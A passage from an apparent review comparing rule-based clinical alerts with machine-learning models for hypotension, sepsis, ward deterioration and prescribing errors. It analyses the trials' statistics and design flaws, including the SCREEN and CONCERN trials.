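Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, in *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (2024), compared the index's standard alarm with simple pressure alarms in 100 patients. The PPV was 31.9% for the index alarm and 32.9% for an alarm set at a pressure of 72. The AUROCs were 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for pressure. An alarm set at 73 agreed with the index alarm 97% of the time. Mulder and colleagues concluded that hospitals could replace the index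 with a simple alarm at 72 or 73.

Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, found one apparent advantage for the index and then explained it. They replayed recordings from 91 patients, whose anaesthetists had not seen the index. An alarm counted as correct if it stayed on until hypotension began:

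| Alarm | Average warning (minutes) | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or more | 2.4 | 31% |
| Index at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 2.6 | 56% |
| Pressure below 70 | 1.8 | 32% |
| Pressure below 72 | 2.2 | 27% |
| Pressure below 75 | 3.5 | 20% |
| Pressure below 72 for 40 seconds | No difference from the index | 50% |

The on-screen message, which waits 40 seconds, was right about twice as often as an immediate pressure alarm. But when Rellum and colleagues made the pressure alarm wait 40 seconds too, most of the difference disappeared. The advantage had come mainly from the delay before the alarm, not from the analysis of the wave. Current monitors do not offer this delay for pressure alarms, so the index was still the better product as sold. Both alarms gave much less warning than the 5 to 15 minutes in the original tests.

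### Stored training data in a live system

The hypotension prediction index reads the patient's arterial trace directly, so late or backdated chart entries do not affect it. But its developers fitted its weights to stored recordings, and live data do not correct them. If nearly every pressure reading below 75 mmHg in those recordings came before hypotension, the index will give a high score to a patient whose current pressure is steady at 72. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, argue that the index may have learned almost entirely from pressure for this reason.

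Testing on prospectively collected data did not reveal the problem either, because the developers chose cases from those recordings by the same rule they had used for the training data. A researcher can expose it only by counting every alarm the monitor would have given, including those for patients whose pressure stayed between 65 and 75.

Stored traces also often lack a record of treatment. Davies and colleagues had to guess when an anaesthetist had intervened, for example from a rise of more than 5 mmHg within 20 seconds. If they missed an intervention, a correct warning followed by prompt treatment would count as a false alarm. Their results were similar under several assumptions, including when they made no adjustment for treatment.

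### Randomised trials of the index

A system can reduce hypotension without predicting it better than a simple alarm, because any early warning may prompt treatment. Most trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index have found less hypotension when it was used. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (2021) studied 99 patients, using a measure of hypotension that combines how far and how long blood pressure was below 65 mmHg. The typical value was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg without it. But patients in the index group also spent more time with high blood pressure and received more phenylephrine, a drug that raises it, which suggests some overtreatment.

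A larger trial of 214 patients found no reduction. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* gives the researchers' possible explanations: the warning time was short, the treatment instructions were complicated, and some anaesthetists ignored the alerts.

Two recent trials had more favourable results. In *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* (2025), a pilot trial of 75 patients having major face, mouth or throat surgery, the median time with low blood pressure was 7 minutes with the index and 46 minutes with usual care. A third group, treated under a protocol without the index, did not differ significantly from the usual-care group. This suggests the protocol alone was not enough, although each group had only about 25 patients. In *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction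 Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* (2026), women having a planned caesarean section had less hypotension and less nausea with the index. The index group wore a finger cuff that measures pressure continuously. If the control group had only an ordinary arm cuff, which measures every few minutes, continuous measurement may explain part of the benefit.

Less hypotension has not yet led to less organ damage. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial by Habicher and colleagues with 150 lung-surgery patients. Using the index reduced hypotension, but kidney injury occurred in 6.7% of patients with the index and 4.2% without it. Only eight patients had kidney injury, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

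The largest of these trials covered 917 patients having abdominal surgery at 28 hospitals. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, found moderate or severe kidney injury in 6.1% of patients whose treatment was guided by the index and 7.0% of those given usual care. The risk ratio was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.49, so the trial could not rule out a large benefit or a large harm. Overall complication rates were also similar, at 31.9% with the index and 29.7% with usual care.

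The researchers did not record blood pressure during the operations or check whether anaesthetists followed the protocol, so the index may have failed to reduce hypotension in this trial, or may have reduced it without protecting the kidneys. The hospitals also had experience with the index, and anaesthetists in the usual-care group could use any other monitor, so usual care may have been better than average. None of these trials compared the index with a plain alarm at 72 or 73 mmHg, so they do not show whether analysing the wave gives patients any added benefit.

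## Rules and models compared on the same task

The Hypotension Prediction Index did little better than a plain pressure alarm once both alarms had a 40-second delay. Results vary more in comparisons of rules with learned models for sepsis, ward deterioration and prescribing errors. Some models clearly outperformed the rule, while others did no better or did worse.

If one system catches more cases but also raises more false alarms, it may only have a lower threshold. The fairest way to compare two systems is therefore to run both on the same patients, adjust the thresholds until both catch the same share of cases, and then count the false alarms. Few studies do all of this, and even fewer do it on live data.

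### ESM v1 in place of a sepsis rule

Ostermayer and colleagues, who had already tested Epic's first sepsis model (ESM v1) in Houston, published a live comparison of that model and a rule in 2025, covering 881,201 emergency patients. Staff first used the rule, which fired when a patient had SIRS signs and a failing organ. ESM v1 then replaced it.

The rule had a sensitivity of 14.25% and a PPV of 7.8%, compared with 15.6% and 8.1% for the model. The rule raised about 12 false alerts for every true one and the model about 11, and each missed roughly 85% of sepsis cases. Time to antibiotics did not differ significantly between the two periods.

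This was a before-and-after study, so the two systems never scored the same patients. If the emergency departments were busier in the second period, or saw more patients with mild sepsis, that could have hidden a benefit or a weakness of the model. A large sample does not solve this problem. The design also cannot show whether the two alerts would catch the same patients. If they would catch different ones, running both would find more cases than either alone. Still, these figures give a hospital that already has the rule little reason to switch to ESM v1.

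### A sepsis model that used clinical notes

On stored data, a Spanish model did much better than the rules. *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection* (Borges-Sa, Giglio and colleagues, 2026) used 218,715 hospital episodes from Palma de Mallorca between 2014 and 2018. The model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It uses 230 variables, 168 of them from terms that software extracted from doctors' and nurses' notes. The final version, BiAlert, combines the model's output with the older Sepsis-2 criteria, which require two SIRS signs and a suspected infection.

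| | AUROC | Sensitivity | False alerts per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-2 rule | 0.89 | 88% | 18.4 |
| Sepsis-2 with qSOFA | 0.90 | 93% | 21.7 |
| Model alone | 0.94 | 93% | 13.7 |
| BiAlert (model with Sepsis-2) | 0.95 | 93% | 13.1 |

BiAlert raised 39.6% fewer false alerts than the rule with the highest AUROC, Sepsis-2 with qSOFA, and caught the same share of cases. Nearly all the improvement came from the model, because adding Sepsis-2 to it removed only 0.6 false alerts per 100 patients.

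Some details of the comparison are inconsistent. The paper describes the combined rule as requiring both Sepsis-2 and qSOFA, but a rule requiring both could not catch more patients than Sepsis-2 alone, as this one reportedly did. The researchers probably tested a rule that accepted either. The published results also imply that about 20% of the tested patients had sepsis, compared with 5.4% of the whole group. At 20%, BiAlert's PPV would be 59%, but at 5.4% the same sensitivity and specificity give about 25%. The relative reduction in false alerts would hardly change, so the difference in prevalence affects the expected workload more than the ranking.

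A more serious doubt is that the model's data may have reflected doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis. A specialist sepsis unit confirmed each case within hours of a person or an alert raising the possibility. The researchers gave the model data from the 48 hours before confirmation, which could include notes written after a doctor had begun to suspect sepsis. Staff had measured procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, in 40% of septic patients but in only 0.8% of the others, and a random forest can learn from the mere presence of such a result. For patients without sepsis, the data came from the first 48 hours of the stay, when doctors may not yet have ordered many tests.

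The rules had advantages too. They count suspected infection, which is a clinician's judgement. The sepsis unit required SIRS signs before it confirmed a case, and one way it identified patients was an automated alert based on SIRS. This may be why the Sepsis-2 rule scored higher than a rule based on Sepsis-3, which had an AUROC of 0.85. To find out how much of the 39.6% would remain on a ward, Borges-Sa and colleagues would have to repeat the comparison using only data recorded before anyone suspected sepsis.

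### Six scores for patients on the ward

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, October 2024) compared six scores for ward deterioration on the same patients, using 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Three of the scores are commercial products that the researchers class as artificial intelligence: eCARTv5, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index. The other three are simple point scores: NEWS2, its predecessor NEWS, and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). In 4.6% of stays, the patient died on the ward or moved from it to intensive care.

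For each score, the researchers chose a lower threshold with sensitivity closest to that of a NEWS of 5, and a higher threshold with specificity closest to that of a NEWS of 7. The PPV is the share of high scores followed by death or a move to intensive care within 24 hours.

| Score | Type | AUROC | PPV, lower threshold | PPV, higher threshold | Median lead time, higher threshold (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
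| eCARTv5 | Commercial | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 11 |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 6 |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 8 |
| Rothman Index | Commercial | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 0 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Commercial | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 1 |
| MEWS | Points | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 5 |

NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, beat Epic's model on every measure in the table. At the lower threshold, NEWS would have flagged 115,301 patients over their whole stays and caught 14,055 of the 16,693 who deteriorated. Epic's model would have flagged 6,170 more patients than NEWS and caught 370 fewer of those who deteriorated. The best commercial score, eCARTv5, would have flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and caught 66 fewer of those who deteriorated.

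The lead times need careful interpretation because the researchers counted every missed event as a lead time of zero. At the higher threshold, the Rothman Index caught only 47.5% of deteriorations, so its median had to be zero however early its correct alerts came. Epic's index caught 53.7%, so its median of one hour also largely reflects misses. The MEWS figure at the lower threshold is not quite comparable either, because MEWS takes only whole-number values and the closest available threshold caught fewer cases than the other scores did.

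Two of the researchers have a financial interest in eCART, which performed best. Edelson owns part of AgileMD, the company behind it, and both Edelson and Churpek hold patents on it. The hospitals had calculated the Rothman Index and Epic's index live, whereas the researchers calculated eCARTv5 and the point scores afterwards from stored records. As the night-shift example showed, backdated vital signs can make a score calculated from stored records appear earlier than it would have on the ward.

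### The same model replayed and live

In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) compared eCARTv5 scores produced live during 162,335 stays with scores calculated later from the records of the same stays. The AUROC was 0.817 for the live scores and 0.825 for the later ones. The researchers suggest that backdated vital signs and later corrections may explain the difference.

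An advantage of 0.008 is too small to explain eCARTv5's lead of 0.087 over Epic's index at Yale. It does make the order of NEWS and the Rothman Index uncertain, because they were only 0.001 apart. NEWS led Epic's index by 0.021, so it would still be ahead after losing 0.008. But neither study ran NEWS live, and it might lose more than eCARTv5 does because it depends entirely on the measurements that nurses are most likely to enter late.

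Churpek and colleagues also compared eCARTv5 with NEWS in a much larger set of stored records, covering 1.77 million stays at 21 hospitals. The AUROC was 0.834 for eCARTv5 and 0.766 for NEWS. Both figures are lower than at Yale, partly because Edelson and colleagues drew one score at random from each stay, whereas Churpek and colleagues used every score. The gap between the two systems was 0.068, almost the same as the 0.066 at Yale.

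The researchers then ran eCARTv5 live for 205,946 new stays, where it reached 0.828. NEWS, again calculated afterwards, reached 0.767. The timing of the data favoured NEWS this time, but eCARTv5 still scored higher by about as much as before. This is the best evidence that a learned score can beat a good point score in live use, though it comes from eCART's developers.

### Triage notes against NEWS

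The reported advantage of machine learning over NEWS was much larger in a British emergency department. *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* (Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues, 2024) used stored records of 174,393 emergency admissions to Salford Royal Hospital. The task was to predict death or critical care within 24 hours of arrival, which happened to about 5% of patients. The best model used BioClinicalBERT, a small language model trained on clinical notes, to process the triage nurse's description along with measurements and blood results.

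The paper's main measure is average precision, roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity. It was 0.92 for the best model and 0.12 for NEWS. When the model's threshold was set to match the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5 or more, 85% of its alerts were correct, compared with 18% for NEWS.

These results may overstate the model's advantage. Watson and colleagues write that they used only data from admission, but the inputs include a "main diagnosis" and the specialty that admitted the patient. If staff settled the diagnosis later in the stay, the model had information that a triage nurse lacks. An admission under the critical-care team would nearly reveal the outcome. NEWS also performed unusually poorly here, with an AUROC of 0.66 compared with 0.83 at Yale.

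One of the simpler models avoids most of this problem. It used only the triage note, the patient's main complaint and basic details such as age. Its AUROC was 0.91 and its average precision 0.55, still far better than NEWS. At the reported threshold, it caught 91% of cases with a PPV of 13%. The nurse writes the triage note before a doctor has seen the patient, and it contains the nurse's impression, which no point score includes. The model may therefore be repeating what the nurse already thinks, but that can still help a department decide whom a doctor should see first.

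Training on medical text also helped. When the researchers gave the same notes, measurements and blood results to a version of the language model trained on general text, its average precision was only 0.44. All of these figures come from one hospital, and the researchers did not run the models live.

### Falls and pressure sores

*Evaluation of ML-Based Clinical Decision Support Tool to Replace an Existing Tool* (Woo, Alhanti and colleagues, 2020) describes two comparisons of old and new tools, run side by side on live patients at Duke University's three hospitals in 2019. The old tool for falls was a list of questions that marked a patient as high risk if any answer met the criteria. The old tool for pressure sores was the Braden scale, a point score that nurses fill in. The new tools were machine-learning models from an outside company.

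| | Patients marked high risk | Events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Falls, question list | 75% | 12.4% |
| Falls, model | 55% | 23.9% |
| Pressure sores, Braden scale | 28.8% | 14.3% |
| Pressure sores, model | 18.6% | 9.8% |

For pressure sores, the model flagged fewer patients than the rule-based tool and missed fewer events. For falls, it also flagged fewer patients but missed nearly twice as many events. The two tools' thresholds were not matched, so the falls results don't show which one ranked patients better. The hospitals had already lowered the model's threshold once because it missed too many falls.

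Among patients who fell, the two tools agreed no more often than expected by chance. Treating patients as high risk if either tool flagged them would therefore have missed only about 3% of falls. But the published figures imply that it would also have put roughly 86% of all patients in the high-risk group, leaving nurses little guidance about whom to watch.

Nurses took precautions for any patient either tool flagged, so some alarms counted as false may have prevented falls. Woo and colleagues could not avoid this problem, because withholding the usual precautions would have been unethical.

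### Prescriptions that no rule covers

A model trained on past prescriptions can look for orders that are unusual for a given kind of patient. For example, it could flag a diabetes drug ordered for someone whose record contains no sign of diabetes, even if no rule covers that combination.

PSNet's *Using a machine learning system to identify and prevent medication prescribing errors* (2019) summarises work in which Rozenblum and colleagues tested such a system on stored data. According to *Study*, a notice from the American Organization for Nursing Leadership, the existing software would not have generated two-thirds of the system's more than 10,000 alerts. In a random sample of the alerts, 92% were accurate and 80% were clinically valid.

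In a live test reported in *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, a commercial system called MedAware analysed 78,017 prescriptions and raised only 282 alerts (0.4%). Doctors changed or stopped 135 of the flagged prescriptions (48%). That compares well with the interaction alerts that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, about 80% of which doctors overrode.

A system can keep its false alerts low by leaving most errors unflagged. To measure how many it misses, a pharmacist has to check the prescriptions it did not flag. Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues reviewed 22 studies in *Machine learning for medication error detection* (2026). They found that studies using unlabelled data to look for outliers often reported a positive predictive value above 75%, but did not systematically measure sensitivity. Few of the 22 studies tested on live data or at a second hospital.

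### Combining rules and a model

Hybrid systems use rules for known hazards and a model for the rest. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) describes one that Jeong, Heo and colleagues built in Seoul to help pharmacists check anticoagulant orders. It has 44 rules about the individual patient, 1,129 rules about drug interactions, and a boosted decision tree model. The team trained the model on 75,200 orders from one hospital, 812 of which had led a pharmacist to intervene. The system flags an order if a rule fires or the model estimates a high enough risk.

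At least two pharmacists reviewed every order in the tests, including those without an alert. The paper gives the total number of alerts from each component, and the overlap follows by subtraction:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C, first test | Hospital C, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 466 | 966 | 417 | 31 |
| Alerts from rules only | 65 | 188 | 107 | 6 |
| Alerts from the model only | 21 | 111 | 9 | 0 |
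| Alerts from both | 2 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Errors caught | 12 | 82 | 22 | 4 |
| Alerts that needed no intervention | 76 | 228 | 95 | 3 |

Only the second test at hospital C, with 31 orders on a single day, was prospective. The hybrid caught all 120 errors in the four tests, but it also raised 402 alerts that needed no intervention, more than three for each error. Pharmacists still considered most of the alerts worth checking. With only 120 errors, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3%.

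Jeong and colleagues do not say which component caught each error, but the table allows some inferences. In the second test at hospital C, the rules caught all four errors, because the model raised no alerts of its own. In the first test there, only nine alerts came from the model alone, so the rules must have caught at least 13 of the 22 errors. At hospitals A and B, the model raised enough alerts of its own that it could have caught all of the errors or none.

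Adding the model to the rules produced 141 more alerts across the four tests, 111 of them at hospital B. The researchers attribute the high number there to missing laboratory results. A missing result can be a real warning, because patients on anticoagulants need regular blood tests, but it can also mean that the result is stored in another system.

The rules also produced many unnecessary alerts. Drug interactions accounted for between 29% and 48% of all alerts at the three hospitals, but few led to an intervention. The other common rule alerts concerned contraindications and excessive doses. The model's training labels covered wrong doses or units, duplicate treatment and drugs that pharmacists had stopped for safety reasons. The researchers intended the model to catch borderline doses that no fixed rule describes.

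Requiring both components to agree would have cut alerts from 522 to 15. But it would have missed at least 105 of the 120 errors, since each alert could have caught at most one. The rules and the model mostly flag different orders, so a hospital that wants the benefit of both has to accept nearly all the false alerts from both.

Jercich, in *Machine learning-based CDS can accurately intercept Rx errors, study finds*, reports that the company Lumio Medical developed an earlier French hybrid of rules and machine learning with 133,179 orders from 10,716 patients. On separate data from the same hospital, it caught 74% of the orders that needed a pharmacist's intervention. None of the errors it missed was life-threatening. Its developers kept the rules partly because the most dangerous errors are rare, so a model has few examples to learn from.

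In *Assessment of a hybrid decision support system using machine learning*, Levivien, Cavagna and colleagues then tested in daily practice whether pharmacists could safely skip the prescriptions that the hybrid scored low. Pharmacists found 3 severe errors among the low-score prescriptions and 50 among the high-score ones. The hybrid could not have detected two of those three with its settings at the time. For example, it lacked the results of a blood test that measures the effect of heparin, and it could not read notes. Ordinary prescribing software detected fewer of the prescriptions with severe errors, because it checked only for drug interactions and doses outside the labelled range.

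Pharmacists could skip the 55% of prescriptions with low scores. This suits a hospital with too few pharmacists to check every prescription, since some would go unchecked anyway. A hospital that already checks every order would save time but miss some problems it now catches.

### Why some models beat the rules and others do not

Some models perform little better than rules. An earlier version of eCART, which used logistic regression, had an AUROC of 0.775 on the stored records of 1.77 million stays, barely above the 0.766 for NEWS. In one of the three health systems, it scored lower than NEWS (0.754 versus 0.808). Learning the weights from data therefore gained very little by itself. The newer version uses boosted trees, more recent training data and trends over time. Its most important inputs include the fastest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours, whereas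 NEWS uses only the latest measurements. Churpek and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so any of them could account for most of the improvement.

The result depends just as much on how well the rule performs. At Yale, Epic's index beat MEWS, by 0.808 to 0.757, but lost to NEWS. A company that compared its model only with MEWS could truthfully report that it outperforms a standard score. Edelson and colleagues propose NEWS as the usual comparator because it performs well, anyone can use it, and its thresholds are already fixed.

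Late data could also make a rule and a model perform similarly, because they delay both. This may have contributed to the similar results of ESM v1 and the SIRS-based rule in emergency departments. Late data cannot be the whole explanation, though, because ESM v2 had a higher PPV than ESM v1 at all four health systems that ran both on the same live patients. ESM v2 could not have improved so much with the same records if late data had been the main limit on ESM v1.

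The choice of outcome can favour either the rule or the model. Edelson and colleagues note that Epic's index appeared to outperform NEWS in two earlier studies, at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University. The Vanderbilt study counted calls to the hospital's rapid response team as deterioration, which would favour Epic's index if staff could see it and called the team because it was high.

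In the prescribing studies, the outcome was usually a pharmacist's decision, which favours a model trained on such decisions over rules taken from drug labels. Pharmacists can also miss errors, and their standards differ. In the Seoul project, the share of orders that needed intervention ranged from 2.6% at hospital A to 12.9% in the small second test at hospital C. Other researchers have used cancelled orders as their label. Hêche and colleagues cite a model trained this way, but only about 70% of the cancelled orders were true errors.

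This problem affects deaths less than it affects staff decisions. When Edelson and colleagues counted only deaths, eCARTv5 still ranked first, but the Rothman Index moved ahead of both versions of NEWS.

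## Whether the alerts change what happens to patients

An accurate alert helps a patient only if someone acts differently because of it. Researchers therefore distinguish a system's clinical validity, or how well its output matches the patient's true condition, from its clinical utility, or whether using it improves care or outcomes.

Suppose that 100 patients would die without alerts. Software flags 80 of them in good time, but staff already know that 50 of the 80 are in danger. Staff act promptly on 15 of the other 30 alerts and miss or dismiss the rest. Earlier treatment saves three of those 15 patients but cannot reverse the illnesses of the other 12, so the alerts reduce deaths by 3% even though the software's sensitivity is 80%.

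The loss at the first step can be large. In the Michigan study of ESM v1 by Wong and colleagues, doctors gave timely antibiotics in 78% of the sepsis cases that the model detected. The last step can also fail. In one trial, use of the Hypotension Prediction Index reduced hypotension, but there was no sign that it reduced kidney injury.

### Randomised trials of all three kinds

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 randomised trials of warning systems outside intensive care in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*. They used a network meta-analysis, which can compare two systems that no trial has tested against each other by using each system's results against usual care. Only nine of the trials met the strict definition of digital surveillance. The main figures for deaths in hospital or within 30 days came from six trials with 13,716 patients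 or hospital stays, and those for unplanned transfers to intensive care came from six trials with 13,441.

| System, compared with usual care | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) | Odds ratio for unplanned transfer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
| Record-trained | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

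An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths or transfers than with usual care. Every interval includes both substantial benefit and substantial harm. For rule-based systems, the odds of death could be 65% lower or more than twice as high. Yin and colleagues rated their confidence in all these comparisons as very low.

Continuous monitoring has the most favourable estimates, but the trials do not show that it is the best of the three. No randomised trial has compared one kind directly with another. The indirect comparison of continuous monitoring with record-trained models gives an odds ratio for death of 0.57, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.45. A separate analysis of the most similar monitoring trials, with 927 patients, found almost the same risk of death with and without monitoring (risk ratio 0.98). The researchers calculated that detecting a 20% reduction in deaths would require 8,262 patients.

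Some of the trials also had serious flaws. CoMET tested a display of patients' predicted risk, but staff tended to move patients they thought were sicker into beds with the display, which could make it look harmful. The figure of 1.22 for record-trained models comes from only two trials, including CoMET, and the figure of 0.91 for rules comes from a single trial of a sepsis alert.

The main analysis leaves out SCREEN, the largest trial of a rule-based alert, because that trial counted deaths in hospital up to 90 days. Adding its 60,055 patients changes the odds ratio for rules to 0.86, but the interval still runs from 0.53 to 1.41. It stays wide because the calculation estimates the effect of rule-based systems in general, allowing for differences between them, and two trials are too few to show how large those differences are, however many patients they include.

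Transfers to intensive care are hard to interpret in any of these trials. Fewer transfers may mean that staff prevented patients from getting worse, or that they failed to notice who needed intensive care.

### The SCREEN trial of a sepsis rule

Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues ran SCREEN in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021 and published it in *JAMA*. The software raised an alert when a patient met two of the three qSOFA criteria within 12 hours. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it. Staff were also trained to respond, as NEJM Journal Watch notes.

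The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward gets the intervention, in random order. All 45 wards began with the software running silently. After two months, five wards switched the alerts on, and five more followed at each later step. The researchers lengthened two steps to three months during the COVID-19 pandemic and excluded periods when a ward was serving as an intensive-care unit. They analysed 43 wards.

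Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises intensive-care trials, gives the results:

| Outcome | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital by day 90 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
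| "Code blue" emergency calls | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |

The crude death rates are almost identical, but the adjusted risk of death is 15% lower with the alerts. The stepped-wedge schedule can produce this pattern because most patients with hidden alerts came early in the trial and most with visible alerts came late, when the pandemic had changed who was in hospital. Of the patients with visible alerts, 11.8% had COVID-19 at admission and 22.7% had weakened immune systems, compared with 5.2% and 15.8% of those with hidden alerts.

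An invented example with two periods shows how the arithmetic works:

| Period | Hidden: patients | Hidden: deaths | Visible: patients | Visible: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 8,000 | 256 (3.2%) | 2,000 | 54 (2.7%) |
| Late | 2,000 | 84 (4.2%) | 8,000 | 286 (3.6%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 340 (3.4%) | 10,000 | 340 (3.4%) |

In each period, patients with visible alerts are about 15% less likely to die. The overall death rates are equal because most patients with visible alerts arrived in the period with higher mortality. An adjusted analysis compares patients within the same period, so it finds the 15% difference.

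The adjustment is therefore necessary, but the usual method assumes that each period has the same effect on every ward. If COVID-19 patients were concentrated on a few wards, or if those wards happened to switch on their alerts as a wave ended, the estimated benefit of the alerts could include a fall in deaths that would have happened anyway. The estimate could equally be too low.

Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* calls the trial's benefit "minuscule", citing a crude reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or one life saved per 1,000 patients. But crude mortality was slightly higher with the alerts (3.18%) than without them (3.14%), and the crude comparison mixes the two stages of the pandemic. The adjusted result corresponds to one fewer death for every 206 patients screened (95% interval 140 to 425), which would be an important benefit if it is right.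 The article's stronger objection is that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor.

It is also unclear how the alerts could have prevented so many deaths. The adjusted ratio implies about 165 fewer deaths than the 1,102 expected without visible alerts. Alerts fired for 4,299 patients on wards where staff could see them. Of these patients, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% when the alerts were hidden, a difference of about 330 patients. Blood cultures and new antibiotics during the stay also rose, by about 10 and 9 percentage points. For these changes alone to explain the result, staff would have had to save roughly one life for every two extra patients given fluids, or for every two or three extra patients given antibiotics. The alerts may also have led nurses to watch patients more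 closely or call doctors sooner, but the adjusted estimate may well be too favourable.

The possible harms depend on the same adjustment as the fall in deaths, so any doubt about that result applies to them too. An increase in *C. difficile* is plausible because antibiotics make the infection more likely. The rise in kidney replacement therapy is harder to explain. It could reflect harm from treatment, sicker patients late in the trial, or patients who survived long enough to need dialysis. A code blue call does not prove that a cardiac arrest occurred, and Yin and colleagues distinguished the two in their analysis.

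### Nurses' charting as a warning sign

The CONCERN system, a record-trained model, looks for signs of worry in nurses' entries. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that nurses often record their concerns in comments attached to a chart, where colleagues rarely read them. The model also uses the timing and frequency of nurses' checks and produces a new score every hour, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. If a nurse who normally measures a patient's vital signs every four hours returns at 01:00 and again at 02:00 and types a comment each time, the extra visits can raise the CONCERN score even if every measurement is normal and NEWS2 stays at 0. Doctors and nurses see the score as green, yellow or red.

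Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested CONCERN in a trial that covered 60,893 hospital encounters and randomised 74 units in two US health systems, rather than individual patients. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with CONCERN and 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Liu writes in *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation* that, after adjustment, the risk of death at any given moment was 36% lower (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.78). The crude and adjusted figures point in the same direction, unlike those in SCREEN.

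Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25% (95% interval 9% to 43%). This rise and the fall in deaths suggest that staff moved patients who needed intensive care and might otherwise have stayed on the ward too long. The trial also reported shorter hospital stays. Liu gives the original ratio for length of stay, 0.91, but Yin and colleagues cite a later correction to 0.96, a reduction of about 4%.

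CONCERN relies on staff behaviour, which is also what made ESM v1 look better than it was. The difference is in who receives the alert. An alert based on a lactate order gives no new information to the doctor who has just placed that order, but a score based on a nurse's visits at 01:00 and 02:00 can pass information to a doctor who has not seen the patient since morning.

A 36% reduction is very large for a coloured display, and other hospitals need to repeat the trial before they can expect the same effect. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, point out that the CONCERN trial took place largely where the system was developed. Nurses elsewhere may chart differently. For example, requiring hourly checks for every patient would remove much of the variation that the model uses. Charting could also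 change if nurses learned that it affected the score.

### Continuous monitoring after surgery

*Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) tested a wrist-mounted monitor on two surgical wards in North Carolina. Patients on both wards wore the monitor, and nurses took the usual measurements every four hours. On one ward, staff could see the monitor's readings and received alerts on their phones. On the other, the researchers covered the screens and turned off all alerts except those for extreme values. The wards swapped roles about every four weeks for a year.

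This design avoids most of SCREEN's problem with time, because both methods were in use throughout the year. It also lets the researchers measure outcomes in patients without visible monitoring. They analysed 798 patients at higher risk because of age or heart-related conditions.

Over the first 48 hours, the typical patient spent 71 minutes with oxygen saturation below 90% with visible monitoring, compared with 104 minutes without it. After adjustment, time below 90% was 14% shorter with visible monitoring (95% interval 5% to 22%). Time with low blood pressure or a fast pulse did not differ significantly.

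It is unclear what the nurses did to raise oxygen levels. About 55% of patients in each group started oxygen therapy, so more frequent use of oxygen does not explain the difference. Nurses may have woken patients, sat them up or adjusted the oxygen they were already receiving. They may also have refitted loose sensors, which would reduce falsely low readings without changing the patient's true oxygen level. Khanna and colleagues had planned to compare nurses' responses, but staff had not recorded them well enough. The researchers also adjusted for death and transfer to intensive care, which monitoring might affect, so the adjusted figure is less reliable than a simple comparison of the randomised groups would be.

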